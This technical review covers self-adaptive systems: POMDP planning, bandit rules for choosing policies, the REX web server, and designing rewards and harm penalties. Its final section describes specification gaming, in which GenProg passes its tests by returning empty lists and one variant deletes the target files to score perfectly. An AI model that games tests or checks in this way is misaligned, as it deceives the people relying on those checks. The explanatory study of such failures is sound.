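### Planning with beliefs about requirements

In *Requirements-aware Models to Support Better Informed Decision-making for Self-adaptation*, García Paucar (2019) replaced the decision network with a POMDP, partly because decision networks scale poorly when a system plans many steps ahead. The resulting system, RE-STORM, has eight states, one for each combination of satisfied and unsatisfied requirements. It cannot observe these states directly, so it estimates the current state from bandwidth use, the number of active links and the time taken to write data. More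 active links, for example, raise its belief that the network satisfies the reliability requirement.

The analyse step of the adaptation loop updates the belief. The plan step then takes up to one second per decision to build a tree of possible future actions and observations and select the action with the best expected long-term reward. Garcia, Samin and Bencomo (2024), in *Decision Making for Self-Adaptation Based on Partially Observable Satisfaction of Non-Functional Requirements*, tested RE-STORM on a simulated network of 25 servers and 300 links. Each run lasted at least 1,000 time steps, with random disturbances lasting 5 to 15 steps. They also applied it to an Internet of Things network and report statistically significant improvements in decision-making.

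García Paucar's thesis reports how RE-STORM behaved under six kinds of disturbance. In two of them, data loss made the tree topology less reliable, and the average belief that the network met its reliability requirement fell below the threshold of 0.9. RE-STORM recognised the problem but kept choosing the tree, because the designers' original rewards favoured it. When a separate component gave reliability more weight in the rewards, RE-STORM used the redundant topology more often and the average belief rose above 0.9.

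In three other disturbances, the averages met all the thresholds both with and without new rewards. The harshest disturbance damaged both topologies at once, and better recognition cannot help much when every available action has poor results. New rewards improved reliability but left it below 0.9, and they pushed performance below its threshold.

RE-STORM also treats the probability that the network satisfies a requirement as the degree to which it does. Garcia and colleagues explain the 0.9 threshold first as a probability of satisfying the requirement and then as having 90% of the links active. The two can require different responses. If an accurate monitor shows that only 80% of the links are active, the network needs repair. If the belief is 0.8 because the monitor is noisy, the network may be fine and the monitor may need replacing.

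### Identifying a task from the results of a known policy

Sometimes a robot can distinguish two situations only by the results of its own actions. *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015) presents a method for a robot that has a library of learned policies and only a few attempts at a new task. During training, the robot runs every policy on examples of every known type of task. It records how well each policy performs and what signals it produces, such as the final score or the sequence of states.

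When the new task begins, the robot has a belief about which type it is facing. It runs a policy π, observes a signal σ and updates its belief β in each type τ:

β_new(τ) ∝ P(σ | τ, π) · β_old(τ)

The symbol ∝ means that the robot then scales the results to add up to 1. It uses the new belief and its records of past performance to choose the next policy.

In one of the simulations, a robot golfer cannot measure the distance to a hole 179 yards away. It has four clubs and has practised on holes at 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards. It first hits the ball with a 3-wood, which averages 215 yards, and can tell only that the ball landed 20 to 50 yards too far. On the practice holes, this club would on average overshoot by 105, 65 or 45 yards or fall 5 yards short, so the result best matches the 170-yard hole. The robot then switches to the 3-iron without having to try the other two clubs. The 3-iron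 averages 180 yards and is the best of the four for the real distance.

In a larger simulation, a base station sent a drone to look for poachers at 68 possible locations. Several versions of the method settled on a location within about 15 flights, roughly a quarter of the flights needed to check every location. A version that picked a policy at random 30% of the time had not settled after 50 flights. A standard bandit algorithm also learned more slowly, because each flight updated its estimate for only one policy, whereas with policy reuse each flight updates the belief about every location.

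Rosman and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely even, because the methods use different information. Policy reuse depends on extensive training, which requires 4,624 combinations of policy and location when each of the 68 locations has its own policy. The quality of the signal also matters. In a simulated telephone service that had to choose the right one of 20 language models for each caller, the method did best when it observed how the caller's mood changed during the call and worst when it observed only whether the call had succeeded.

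The delivery robot could use the same approach if slow trips by route two usually meant that the whole building was crowded. After one slow trip by route two, the robot would then expect worse performance from route one as well. A simple count of successes and failures would leave the estimate for route one unchanged.

### Situations missing from the list

Rosman and colleagues give the example of a golfing robot facing a hole 179 yards away, a distance at which it had never practised. After three shots, it assigned a probability of almost 1 to facing the 170-yard hole it had practised on. This mistake did no harm, because the same club suits both distances. Their definition of a type allows for such mistakes, since two tasks belong to the same type if every policy in the library performs almost equally well on both.

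On a 300-yard hole, a 3-wood shot would fall about 85 yards short. Such a miss would be extraordinarily unlikely on the 220-yard practice hole, where the shot falls about 5 yards short on average with a standard deviation of 8, and even less likely on the shorter holes. Bayes' rule would still move the belief towards 220 yards, because it only compares the listed types with one another.

The denominator of Bayes' rule is the overall probability of the observation under the listed situations, and a very low value can be a sign that none of them fits. Suppose a flooded corridor makes the delivery robot take an hour by route one. If such a trip has a probability of 0.0001 when the route is blocked and 0.000001 when it is clear, the belief in a block rises from 0.2 to 0.96. The belief is then close to certainty, although the overall probability of such a trip under the robot's model was only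 about 1 in 48,000.

An adaptation logic can track this probability and raise an alarm when it stays well below its usual level. Engineers first have to measure the usual level in known situations, because a detailed reading, such as a full laser scan, is improbable in any situation. They also have to accept some false alarms. If one in 1,000 readings in known situations falls below the threshold, a robot that takes 10,000 readings a day will raise about ten false alarms. Waiting for several readings in a row below the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection.

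Another option is to add "something else" to the list of situations, with a small initial probability and a wide range of possible observations. If its initial probability is 0.01 and an hour-long trip has a probability of 0.01 in that situation, the robot's belief in "something else" after the flood would be about 0.83. Designers have to guess these two probabilities because there is no data on a situation that hasn't been described.

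Bencomo and colleagues propose measuring "Bayesian surprise", the difference between the beliefs before and after an event. If the surprise is large, the system can either adapt or hold off and flag a possible abnormality. On its own, this measure could miss the flood. A second hour-long trip would move the belief in a block only from 0.96 to 0.9996, so the surprise would be small even though the trip still fits the model very badly. An ordinary report of a block, which moves the belief from 0.2 to 0.69, would count as more surprising.

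Once the delivery robot detects an unlisted situation, it can switch to a fallback, such as stopping and calling a person. It should also keep the trip out of its records for "route one is blocked", so that the mistake does not distort its weights.

Adapting to the new situation is much harder. In *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems*, a position paper without experiments, Dusparic and Cardozo (2021) point out that a system may lack the sensors or concepts to represent what has happened. The delivery robot, for example, may have no way to detect water. They warn that learning a new behaviour from scratch during operation could harm performance, and suggest starting from the behaviour for the most similar known situation and adjusting it. But a response that works in a similar situation may fail in the new one. The flood looks most like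 a blocked route, and the usual response, taking route two, fails if the water has reached that route as well.

The system may also be unable to achieve its goal. Dusparic and Cardozo suggest that it should then decide whether achieving part of the goal is better than failing, and tell a person which states it can still reach. The delivery robot might offer to leave its load at a dry point on the way to B. They argue that researchers should work out how to build ethical rules into such systems before letting them change their own goals without human supervision.

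## Choosing a policy from the weights

Once the adaptation logic has recognised the situation, it needs a rule to choose a policy from the weights. With weights of 0.9 for route one and 0.1 for route two, one common rule sends the delivery robot along route one every time, while another sends it along route two on about one trip in ten. The rule therefore determines how much the robot explores and which policies it has evidence about when it next recalculates the weights.

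### Rules that use only the weights

The simplest rule picks the policy i with the highest weight wᵢ:

choice = argmax wᵢ

KnowLang's robot follows this rule, so it never tries route two until route one fails, even if a new door has since made route two quicker. But the robot wastes no trips on a route that looks worse, and engineers who know the weights can predict every choice. The rule works well when the designer's ranking is reliable.

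Another rule draws a policy at random, in proportion to the weights:

pᵢ = wᵢ / Σ wⱼ

Here pᵢ is the probability of choosing policy i. The robot now takes route two on one trip in ten, however well route one works. This keeps its records of both routes up to date. But if route one takes 10 minutes and route two takes 18, it also adds 0.8 minutes to the average trip, and this delay continues until the weights change. Proportional drawing works well when a designer intends the weights as shares of the choices, but poorly when the weights are success estimates. If one route succeeds on 95% of trips and the other on 30%, the robot would still take the worse route 24% of the time.

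Epsilon-greedy lets the designer set the amount of exploration directly. With probability 1 − ε the robot takes the route with the highest weight, and with probability ε it picks any route at random. If ε is 0.1, it takes route two on 5% of trips, since half of the random picks land on route one. The rule is easy to program and explain, but its random picks ignore the weights. With dozens of policies, it tries the worst one as often as the second best.

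Softmax makes exploration depend on how much worse a policy looks:

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(wⱼ/τ)

The temperature, τ, controls how evenly the rule spreads its choices. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the robot takes route two on 31% of trips if τ is 1 and on 1.8% if τ is 0.2. The rule rarely tries very poor policies but often tries those with weights close to the best, which is usually what a designer wants.

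τ is hard to choose because its effect depends on the units of the weights. Suppose the weights are negative trip times, so that shorter trips rank higher, and τ is 1. In minutes, the weights of routes one and two are −10 and −18, and the robot takes route two about once in 3,000 trips. In hours, the weights are −0.17 and −0.30, and the robot takes route two on 47% of trips.

### Telling an untested policy from a poor one

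None of these rules accounts for how much evidence supports a weight. Suppose route one has succeeded on 45 of 50 trips and route two has an estimated success rate of 0.5. If that estimate comes from one success in two trips, a few more trips might show that route two is excellent. If it comes from 50 successes in 100 trips, further trials would almost certainly be wasted. The robot explores equally in both cases because the weight is the same. KnowLang's initial weight of 0.1 has the same problem, because a designer's guess about an untried route looks identical to the result of many failures.

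To distinguish these cases, the system has to store a measure of uncertainty with each weight. The count of past trials is enough for UCB1, the best-known of the upper confidence bound rules. UCB1 first tries every policy once and then picks the one with the highest value of

x̄ᵢ + √(2 ln t / nᵢ)

where x̄ᵢ is the policy's average reward so far, nᵢ is the number of times the system has tried it, and t is the total number of trials. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the system tries a policy more often and grows slowly while the system neglects it.

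The bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For independent rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that an average of n trials falls short of the true mean by at least b is at most exp(−2nb²). Substituting UCB1's bonus for b gives a bound of t⁻⁴, which after 52 trials is about one in 7 million. The average plus the bonus is therefore an optimistic but defensible estimate of how good the policy could be.

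If route two has succeeded on one of two trips, it scores 0.5 + 1.99 = 2.49 and route one scores 0.9 + 0.40 = 1.30, so the robot takes route two. If every further trip by route two failed, the robot would take it five more times before returning to route one. If route two has instead succeeded on 50 of 100 trips, it scores 0.82 and route one scores 1.35, so the robot takes route one.

UCB1 tries a worse option more often when its success rate is close to that of the best option. If route one succeeds on 90% of trips and route two on 10%, about 16 of the first 1,000 trips go by route two. If the rates are 95% and 90%, about 360 do, but each of those trips lowers the chance of success by only 5 percentage points.

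Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, stores a probability distribution for each policy's success rate. Before each choice, it draws one random value from every distribution and picks the policy with the highest draw. For a policy with s successes and f failures, and no initial preference among success rates, the draw is

θᵢ ~ Beta(1 + sᵢ, 1 + fᵢ)

The beta distribution is flat before the first trial and narrows around the observed success rate as evidence accumulates. An uncertain policy has a wide distribution that occasionally produces a high draw, which leads the robot to try it. The robot therefore chooses each route with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. If route one had succeeded in 45 of 50 trials, the robot would choose an untried route two about 12% of the time.

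The table gives the probability that the robot takes route two on its next trip, when route one has that same record.

| Rule | Route two succeeded on 1 of 2 trips | Route two succeeded on 50 of 100 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Highest weight | 0% | 0% |
| Proportional drawing | 36% | 36% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| UCB1 | 100% | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | 4% | less than one in a million |

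Both UCB1 and this form of Thompson sampling assume that success rates stay constant. If route one deteriorates after 10,000 good trips, the old successes will keep its estimated success rate too high for a long time unless the update rule gives recent trips more weight.

### A web server that chooses among 42 versions of itself

With two routes, the robot can keep a separate record for each. Larger systems may have dozens of policies, many of which differ in only one detail. In *REX*, Porter, Grieves and colleagues (2016) showed how such a system can learn about several policies from a single trial. REX is a Lancaster University platform that builds a program from interchangeable components and replaces them while the program runs.

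The test case for REX was a web server made of more than 30 components, some of which had alternatives. The server can start a new thread for each client or use a fixed pool of threads. It can send files as they are, compress them with one of two algorithms, keep copies in one of six kinds of cache, or both cache and compress them. That makes 1 + 2 + 6 + 12 = 21 ways of producing a response, and with two ways of handling clients there are 42 possible assemblies. REX finds them by starting from the main component and searching for every component that can fill each of its needs. This report treats each assembly as a policy.

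Porter and colleagues ran every assembly under different patterns of requests to find out whether the choice mattered. These are some of the average response times, in milliseconds, for the fastest assembly of each kind.

| Requests | No caching or compression | Caching | Caching and compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large text files, mostly repeats | 11.94 | 9.56 | 0.70 |
| Small images, mostly repeats | 1.22 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
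| Large text files, cycling through 20 | 19.27 | 19.66 | 3.04 |
| Small text files, cycling through 20 | 1.25 | 2.93 | 2.52 |

For large, repeated text files, caching and compression together made the server 17 times as fast. For 20 small text files, caching more than doubled the response time, because searching the cache took longer than reading the disk. Any fixed choice of assembly would therefore have been slow for some of the traffic.

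REX learns with a linear regression, which predicts an assembly's reward by adding up the contributions of its components. The reward is 1 divided by the average response time. The model has 11 coefficients:

- one for a baseline server
- one for using a thread pool
- three for compressing, caching or doing both
- one for the alternative compression algorithm
- five for the alternative caches

One trial of an assembly with a thread pool changes the predictions for all 21 assemblies that use a thread pool. If a developer added a seventh kind of cache, the number of assemblies would rise from 42 to 48, but the model would need only one more coefficient.

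The regression is Bayesian, so it produces a probability distribution over the coefficients instead of a single best estimate. REX uses this distribution for Thompson sampling in rounds of about ten seconds. In each round, it draws one set of 11 coefficients, uses them to predict the reward for each of the 42 assemblies, and installs the one with the highest prediction. At the end of the round, it records the actual reward and updates the distribution.

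The delivery robot could share evidence in the same way if it had to choose both a route and a speed. Suppose route one takes 10 minutes at low speed and 7 at high speed, and route two takes 18 minutes at low speed. An additive model would predict 15 minutes for route two at high speed, without a trial. The prediction would be wrong if route two had tight corners where a fast robot drops its load. The designer could add a coefficient for that combination, but would first have to suspect that it mattered. Porter and colleagues gave the combination of caching and compression its own coefficient.

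### How quickly REX learned

Porter and colleagues compared REX with a system that tries each assembly once for ten seconds, taking 420 seconds in total, and then keeps the best. They repeated each learning experiment 1,000 times and measured regret, the gap between the reward of the chosen assembly and that of the best one.

With small text files and mostly repeated requests, REX reached very good response times after about 50 seconds. With large text files it needed about 200 seconds, partly because the server completed fewer requests in each round and so produced less data. The hardest test used recorded requests to a NASA web server, with a highly variable mix of files. Regret fell steadily until about round 40, or 400 seconds, which is hardly faster than trying every option once. Sharing evidence saved the most time when conditions stayed the same from one round to the next.

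REX begins with an optimistic estimate of the baseline reward, so that untried assemblies look better than tried ones. Porter and colleagues set it to 1, which they describe as higher than any reward the server would earn. But the best caching assembly achieved a response time of 0.59 milliseconds on small text files, which gives a reward of about 1.7. They divided the estimate by ten for the large text files, where rewards were much lower. They suggest that a system could set these values automatically by sampling some response times first.

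Learning during normal service was practical because switching assemblies barely interrupted the server. A complete change took 1.35 seconds on average on a busy server and 5.8 seconds at worst, but the server kept working for nearly all of that time, with individual pauses lasting millionths of a second. REX also treats every assembly as valid, so a poor choice only reduces speed. A robot's exploratory choice could injure someone, so designers would have to restrict exploration to acceptable policies.

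### Remembering earlier conditions

When Porter and colleagues changed the request pattern every ten rounds, the basic version of REX showed no clear improvement. It had barely learned which assembly suited one pattern before the next began, and the old results were then a poor guide to the new pattern.

They solved this by adding a classifier that sorts the current requests into one of four environments, based on whether most are for text and whether they are varied or repetitive. Seven more coefficients in the regression allow the effect of caching, for example, to differ between repetitive and varied traffic. With the classifier, REX learned during the first two changes of pattern and chose well from then on. Regret rose briefly after each change because REX assumes that the next ten seconds will resemble the last ten.

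Porter and colleagues wrote the classifier's rules by hand, and one rule is questionable. It counts traffic as repetitive if more than half of the requests are for one type of file, such as text. By this rule, requests that cycle through 20 small text files are repetitive, even though caching made the server slower for that traffic. The classifier handles situation recognition, so when it makes a mistake, REX records its results under the wrong environment.

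*Dynamically Increasing Agents Set-Size in Bayesian Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Framework* (Alsomali, Marcolino and colleagues, 2026) replaces the handwritten classifier with a pool of UCB1 learners, each specialised in one environment. The system assigns each learner a probability of fitting the current conditions, draws one learner according to these probabilities and follows its recommendation. It then updates the probabilities according to how well each learner predicted the reward. If no learner predicts the rewards well for several steps in a row, the system adds a new one and keeps the old ones in case their conditions return.

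In simulations with 40 options, a version of the method that also tunes its own exploration had about half the regret of discounted Thompson sampling, which gives older results less weight. In a more varied set of environments, it kept this advantage with 12 environments but fell behind as the number grew towards 24. Alsomali and colleagues tested the method on measured response statistics for 38 web server configurations, where it outperformed the standard methods. Each type of content lasted 800 to 1,000 steps, which is more than two hours at REX's pace of one step every ten seconds. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the method would handle traffic that changes every few minutes.

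### Comparing the rules on one server

Researchers can compare choice rules fairly only if they test them on the same system. *Emergent Web Server* (Rodrigues Filho, Alberts and colleagues, 2022) therefore released the server with the 42 assemblies as a public test platform. A learning program can list the assemblies, install one, collect response times, and add or remove components while the server runs. The platform replaces components without losing requests and includes epsilon-greedy as an example.

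Rodrigues Filho and colleagues say the REX experiments needed 6 to 20 trials to find the best assembly with high confidence. This is somewhat generous, because regret on the NASA requests kept falling until round 40. They also describe a 2019 experiment by Porter and Rodrigues Filho, in *Distributed Emergent Software*, which used UCB1 on the same server. UCB1 converged towards the best assembly for each workload but kept retrying worse ones to check that they were still worse.

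In a 2025 paper, *Exploring Multi-armed Bandits Learning Strategies in the Emergent Web Server*, Rockembach, Garofalo and colleagues ran UCB1 and epsilon-greedy on the platform for 500 or 1,000 rounds. Epsilon-greedy had the better average response time when all requests were for text. UCB1 did better when requests were for images or a mix of text and images, because epsilon-greedy sometimes picked very slow assemblies at random.

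UCB1 may have done poorly on text because of the reward's units. Rockembach and colleagues used negative response time in milliseconds as the reward. After 500 rounds spread evenly over 42 assemblies, UCB1's bonus is still about 1 millisecond in these units. In the REX measurements for small, repeated text files, the best assembly with a cache was only 0.6 milliseconds faster than the best one without. If the differences were similar in Rockembach and colleagues' experiment, the bonus would have outweighed them, and UCB1 would have kept trying assemblies that were clearly slower.

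Rockembach and colleagues partly attribute UCB1's success on mixed requests to its ability to adjust when request behaviour changes. Their printed code makes this doubtful, since both algorithms average all past rewards with equal weight, however old they are. They also describe only one experiment for each workload, which is too few to establish which algorithm is better for this server, because epsilon-greedy could win or lose a single run by luck.

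The problem of units is well known. In *An Online Incremental Learning Approach for Configuring Multi-arm Bandits Algorithms*, Alsomali, Rodrigues-Filho and colleagues multiplied UCB1's bonus by an adjustable constant c, which a second learning program tuned during operation. In a simulated web server with average response times between 0.1 and 0.7, standard UCB1 chose the best of 20 options about 45% of the time and the best of 160 options 10% of the time. With tuning, these rates rose to about 95% and 80%.

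The formula explains the decline, because after 4,000 steps spread evenly over 160 options, the standard bonus is about 0.8, more than the whole range of average response times. Tuning slows computation, and with 160 options the adaptive version took nearly four times as long. A designer who knows the range of possible rewards can avoid some of this computation by rescaling the rewards before the system starts.

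### Which rule to use

Exploration is worthwhile when a bad trial does little harm and the system has many similar choices ahead of it. Suppose route one takes 10 minutes, and there is a 10% chance that renovations have cut route two from 18 minutes to 6. A trial of route two takes 16.8 minutes on average, which is 6.8 minutes longer than route one. If one trial reveals the new time, the expected saving is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 minutes on each later trip, so it takes 17 further trips to make up the extra time. A robot should therefore try route two if it has 200 deliveries to make, but not if it has only ten.

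Where exploration is worthwhile, Thompson sampling is a good default because it automatically explores less as evidence accumulates. UCB1 is a reasonable alternative if the designer can put rewards on a known scale. Epsilon-greedy is adequate when there are only a few policies and all are tolerable. When there are many policies with shared parts, a model like REX's will matter more than the choice between these rules. None of this applies if a trial could cause serious harm, since no amount of time saved would compensate for an injury. The robot could still gather evidence safely by driving route two without a load when the building is empty.

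Rules that stay with one policy for longer are better when switching is slow or disruptive. Proportional drawing with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 changes route about 18 times in 100 trips, and with nearly equal weights about 50 times. This doesn't matter for a delivery robot, which chooses afresh at A each time, but it would be a serious problem for a cloud service whose servers take minutes to start. Frequent switching can also spoil the measurements. Rockembach and colleagues waited five seconds after each change to let the server settle before measuring it.

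Designers can reduce switching by making the system keep each choice for a minimum time, or by requiring a new policy to look better by enough to outweigh the disruption of switching. They can also have the system explore only during a trial period and then commit to the policy that performed best. *A Mechanism-Level Comparison of ETC, UCB, and Thompson Sampling Under Finite-Horizon Constraints* (Fan, 2026) found this approach highly sensitive to the length of the trial period. The system may commit to the wrong policy if the period is too short, and it wastes time on poor policies if the period is too long.

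After an accident, investigators need to find out why the system chose as it did. This is fairly easy with the highest-weight rule and UCB1, because the same stored numbers always lead to the same choice if the program breaks ties in a fixed way. The system must still log those numbers at each decision, since later updates will overwrite them.

Random rules can be as reproducible as deterministic ones. Computers normally produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If a system logs the seed, the position in the sequence, the weights and the software version, investigators can repeat any choice exactly. The system should also log the probability of each choice and whether the choice was exploratory.

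The epsilon-greedy code published by Rockembach and colleagues logs which assembly it selected, but it sets no seed and does not record whether the selection was a random trial. REX's published algorithm stores every past assembly and reward, so investigators could reconstruct how probable a choice was, but not the particular coefficients the algorithm drew. If a robot with either kind of log hit someone on route two, investigators might be unable to tell whether the robot took that route because its estimated reward was higher or only to try it out.

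## Scoring the consequences of an action

The adaptation logic has to turn an action's outcome into a reward before it can recalculate its weights. KnowLang leaves most of this to the designer. In the two-route example, Vassev and colleagues count only successes and failures. In the crosswalk example, the weights shift when a sequence of actions does not achieve its goal satisfactorily, but Vassev does not define "satisfactorily". A load that arrives scratched and 20 minutes late could count as a success or a failure.

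### Success or a graded score

A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure suits goals that a system either meets or misses. But it gives a 10-minute delivery the same score as a 30-minute one, so it doesn't train a robot to choose the quicker route.

A graded score records by how much an action succeeded or failed. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour. One common method calculates a satisfaction margin, which is positive if a run met its specification and negative if it did not. If deliveries must take at most 20 minutes, a 12-minute trip scores +8 and a 23-minute trip scores −3. If trips by route one then lengthen from 12 minutes to 19, every trip still counts as a success, but the margin falls from 8 to 1, which gives the robot time to react before deliveries are late.

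Software that adds and removes servers also needs early warning. According to *SAIR* (2026), rewards based on a single threshold produce systems that add capacity only after a violation and then swing between too many servers and too few. *Learning to Remember* (2026) instead bases its reward on both a target response time of 20 milliseconds and a violation threshold of 50 milliseconds.

Either kind of score depends on how accurately the system knows the outcome. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, simulated a two-armed robot that passed a cube between its arms or inserted a peg, and varied the objects' position and friction to cause failures. The robot judged success from joint data alone. It marked 500 cube runs and 500 peg runs as successes, but 47.6% of the cube runs and 31.8% of the peg runs had failed. The rates are high partly because Bedi deliberately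 made the tasks difficult. A detector that used a camera image of the final state caught 99% of the false successes with the cube and 94% with the peg.

### How long to wait

*Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) lists how long the effects of common cloud decisions take to appear. Rerouting requests shows results in seconds, adding servers in seconds to minutes, and moving a service to another machine in minutes to hours. If a new server takes two minutes to start, a score taken after 30 seconds includes its cost but none of its benefit, and the system learns not to add servers. A score taken after an hour also includes the effects of many later decisions.

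Some effects arrive too late to wait for, so designers account for them in the immediate reward. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) does this for an app that encourages people to look after their teeth. The app's immediate reward includes a penalty for the delayed negative effects of its interventions. The same method works for the robot whose steep ramp drains the battery. Route one earns 10 points but prevents a second delivery worth 6.3 points after discounting. If the designer subtracts 6.3 from route one's immediate reward, it scores 3.7 against 7 for route two, and the robot correctly chooses route two even if it scores each trip separately.

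### Combining several goals

Most systems have more than one goal, and the usual way to combine them is a weighted sum. Ghahremani and Giese (2021), in *Hybrid Planning with Receding Horizon*, use one for Znn.com, a simulated news site:

U = 0.4 × response time + 0.2 × content quality + 0.1 × server utilisation − 0.3 × cost

The response-time score is 1 − RT/90, where RT is the response time in seconds and requests time out after 90 seconds. Quality is 0, 0.5 or 1.

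Response time has twice the weight of quality, but the scales also affect how much each one counts. With one client and one server, cutting the response time from 9 seconds to 0.9 raises U by only 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036, while reducing quality from medium to low lowers U by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The site would therefore make readers wait 9 seconds rather than show them simpler pages. Designers can catch such mistakes by calculating a few trade-offs like this one and checking whether they would accept them.

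A weighted sum can also hide a problem. Khilji and colleagues re-examined a learned autoscaler whose published cost function gave a weight of 0.90 to meeting service targets, 0.09 to resources and 0.01 to reconfigurations. The autoscaler changed its configuration about 1,500 times in each test period, while a simple threshold controller did so 56 times, but with a weight of 0.01 this difference barely affected the total. When Khilji and colleagues raised the reconfiguration weight to 0.30, the threshold controller's advantage grew from 99 cost units to 487. They recommend reporting each measure separately, and argue that service targets are requirements the system should not be able to trade for savings elsewhere.

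### Which choice gets the credit

If the robot drives fast along route one and drops its load on the last corner, the cause may be the speed it chose at the start. Blaming the final action does not show whether the route or the speed was at fault.

Learning classifier systems store their knowledge as if-then rules. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Reichhuber and Tomforde, 2022) explains that several rules may recommend the same action, and that when the reward arrives, the system updates every rule that recommended the last action. This shares credit fairly among the rules that agreed, but it doesn't separate the effects of two choices that always occur together.

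To separate the effects of route and speed, the robot has to vary one while keeping the other fixed. If it drops the load on 12 of 40 fast trips along route one but on only 1 of 40 slow ones, speed is the likely cause, and the policy's weights should shift towards driving slowly. The weight of route one should then depend mainly on the slow trips, because the robot will drive it slowly from now on.

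### Bad policy, bad luck or changed conditions

A route that works on 90% of trips will still fail three or more times in about 7% of ten-trip runs. A robot that makes hundreds of deliveries will have many runs this bad, so a few failures are weak evidence against a policy.

Changed conditions are harder to rule out, because they can produce a long run of real failures. The best remedy is to compare policies under the same conditions. Khilji and colleagues ran each pair of autoscalers on the same 30 stretches of recorded workload, so a busy period affected both. A robot can't take both routes on one trip, but it can log the time of day and how crowded the building was, and compare similar trips. If both routes get slower in the same week, the cause is probably the building or the robot's wheels, but if only route one does, something has probably changed on that route.

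The comparison also needs a sensible alternative. When measurements arrived 10 seconds late, the learned autoscaler beat the threshold controller by 965 cost units, but it beat a controller like those cloud operators use by only 23. Most of its apparent success came from the threshold controller's very poor handling of late data.

### When someone stops the action

If an operator or a shield stops the robot halfway, nobody knows how the trip would have ended. Leaving such trips out of the record can hide a policy's failures. Suppose a policy completes 90 of 100 trips and an operator stops the other ten just before a collision. Without the stopped trips, its success rate is 100%. Counting every stop as a failure is safer, but it penalises the policy when a cleaner stops the robot to mop the floor.

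The record should therefore have a third category, "interrupted", and should state what the policy was about to do, who or what stopped it, and why. If the operator then drives the robot to its destination, the delivery should not count as the policy's success, but the operator's actions are still worth keeping. Wan and colleagues describe two systems that learn from such actions. Sirius weights recorded takeovers by how reliable the robot has been in that state. HIL-SERL adds operators' corrections to the training data and reached near-perfect success on precise manipulation tasks within a few hours.

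The number of times a human takes over is a poor score on its own. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report miles per disengagement, where a disengagement is any time the automation switches off or the safety driver takes control. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that this measure ignores how difficult the roads were and how serious the outcome would have been without the disengagement. A cautious safety driver also makes the car score worse while preventing collisions. Over many trips, operators' habits can also distort the weights.

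### A policy that succeeds more often and injures people

Suppose a robot can choose between two policies. Policy A reaches its goal in 90% of uses, and its failures only cause delay. Policy B reaches its goal in 99.9% of uses, but the one use in 1,000 that fails injures someone. A robot that scores policies by their success rate gives policy A 0.9 and policy B 0.999, so it learns to use policy B.

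Penalizing harm can reverse this ranking. If a success scores 1, a delay 0 and an injury −H, then B's expected score is 0.999 − 0.001H. This falls below 0.9 when H is more than 99.

H can be set in money, using estimates from outside the robot's own scoring system. *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, lists the average cost to society as £1,300 for an injury that causes up to six days off work, £45,600 for one that causes seven or more, and £2,264,000 for a death. If a delay costs £5, policy A costs an average of £0.50 per use. Policy B costs an average of £1.30 per use if its injuries are minor and £45.60 if they are serious, so A is better in both cases.

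British practice also gives safety extra weight. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a summary of the regulator's view, says that a safety measure is reasonably practicable unless its costs are grossly disproportionate to its benefits. If a delay cost £20, using A would add £2 of delay per use to avoid £1.30 of minor injuries, so comparing the two amounts directly would favour B. But if "grossly disproportionate" meant more than twice the benefit, up to £2.60 of delay would be acceptable and the employer should still use A.

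Setting the correct penalty for harm, H, does not help if the robot applies it only after an injury. The chance of no injury in 200 uses of policy B is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. In those cases the robot records 200 successes and an injury rate of zero, so the expected penalty it calculates is zero however large H is. In the other 18% of cases, the robot learns of the danger only after injuring someone.

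Both the severity and the probability of harm must therefore come from a hazard analysis, in which engineers work out before deployment what could go wrong, how often and how badly. The designer can then subtract the expected harm, 0.001 × H, from policy B's score on every use, starting with the first, and prevent a record without accidents from reducing this penalty. The engineers' estimate may be wrong, but it can draw on braking tests, records of similar machines and counts of people in the corridor, none of which appear in a short history of deliveries.

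### Checking whether the harm cost is large enough

A penalty that puts A ahead of B can still be far too small. With H = 100, a robot that scores 0 for staying parked would drive whenever its chance of injuring someone was below about 1%. To lower that threshold to one in a million, H would have to be about a million.

Knox and colleagues applied this kind of test to published reward functions for self-driving cars. Seven of the nine they could evaluate gave a higher score to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that stays parked. For the other two, they calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally. Under the strictest of the nine, driving would score at least as well as staying parked even for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans do.

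One objection to a large penalty is that it teaches an untrained robot never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a reasonably good policy, or with a small penalty that is raised to its true value as the driving improves. The second method should be used in a simulator, because a real robot would drive worst while the penalty was lowest.

### Scores that rise without serving the goal

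A proxy score measures something that usually accompanies the goal. Suppose the robot earns its reward when a beacon detects it at B. Driving fast, it reaches B on 99% of trips but loses the load on 30% of those, while driving slowly, it reaches B on 95% of trips and always keeps the load. Driving fast scores higher but delivers only 69% of loads. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) relates this to Goodhart's law, under which a measure that seems closely tied to the goal can lose that connection once a system optimises it strongly.

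*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by generating variants and keeping those that pass the most tests. The tests for a faulty sorting program checked whether its output was in order, and GenProg passed them by making the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a variant's output matched target files. One variant deleted the target files, after which it and the others received perfect scores.

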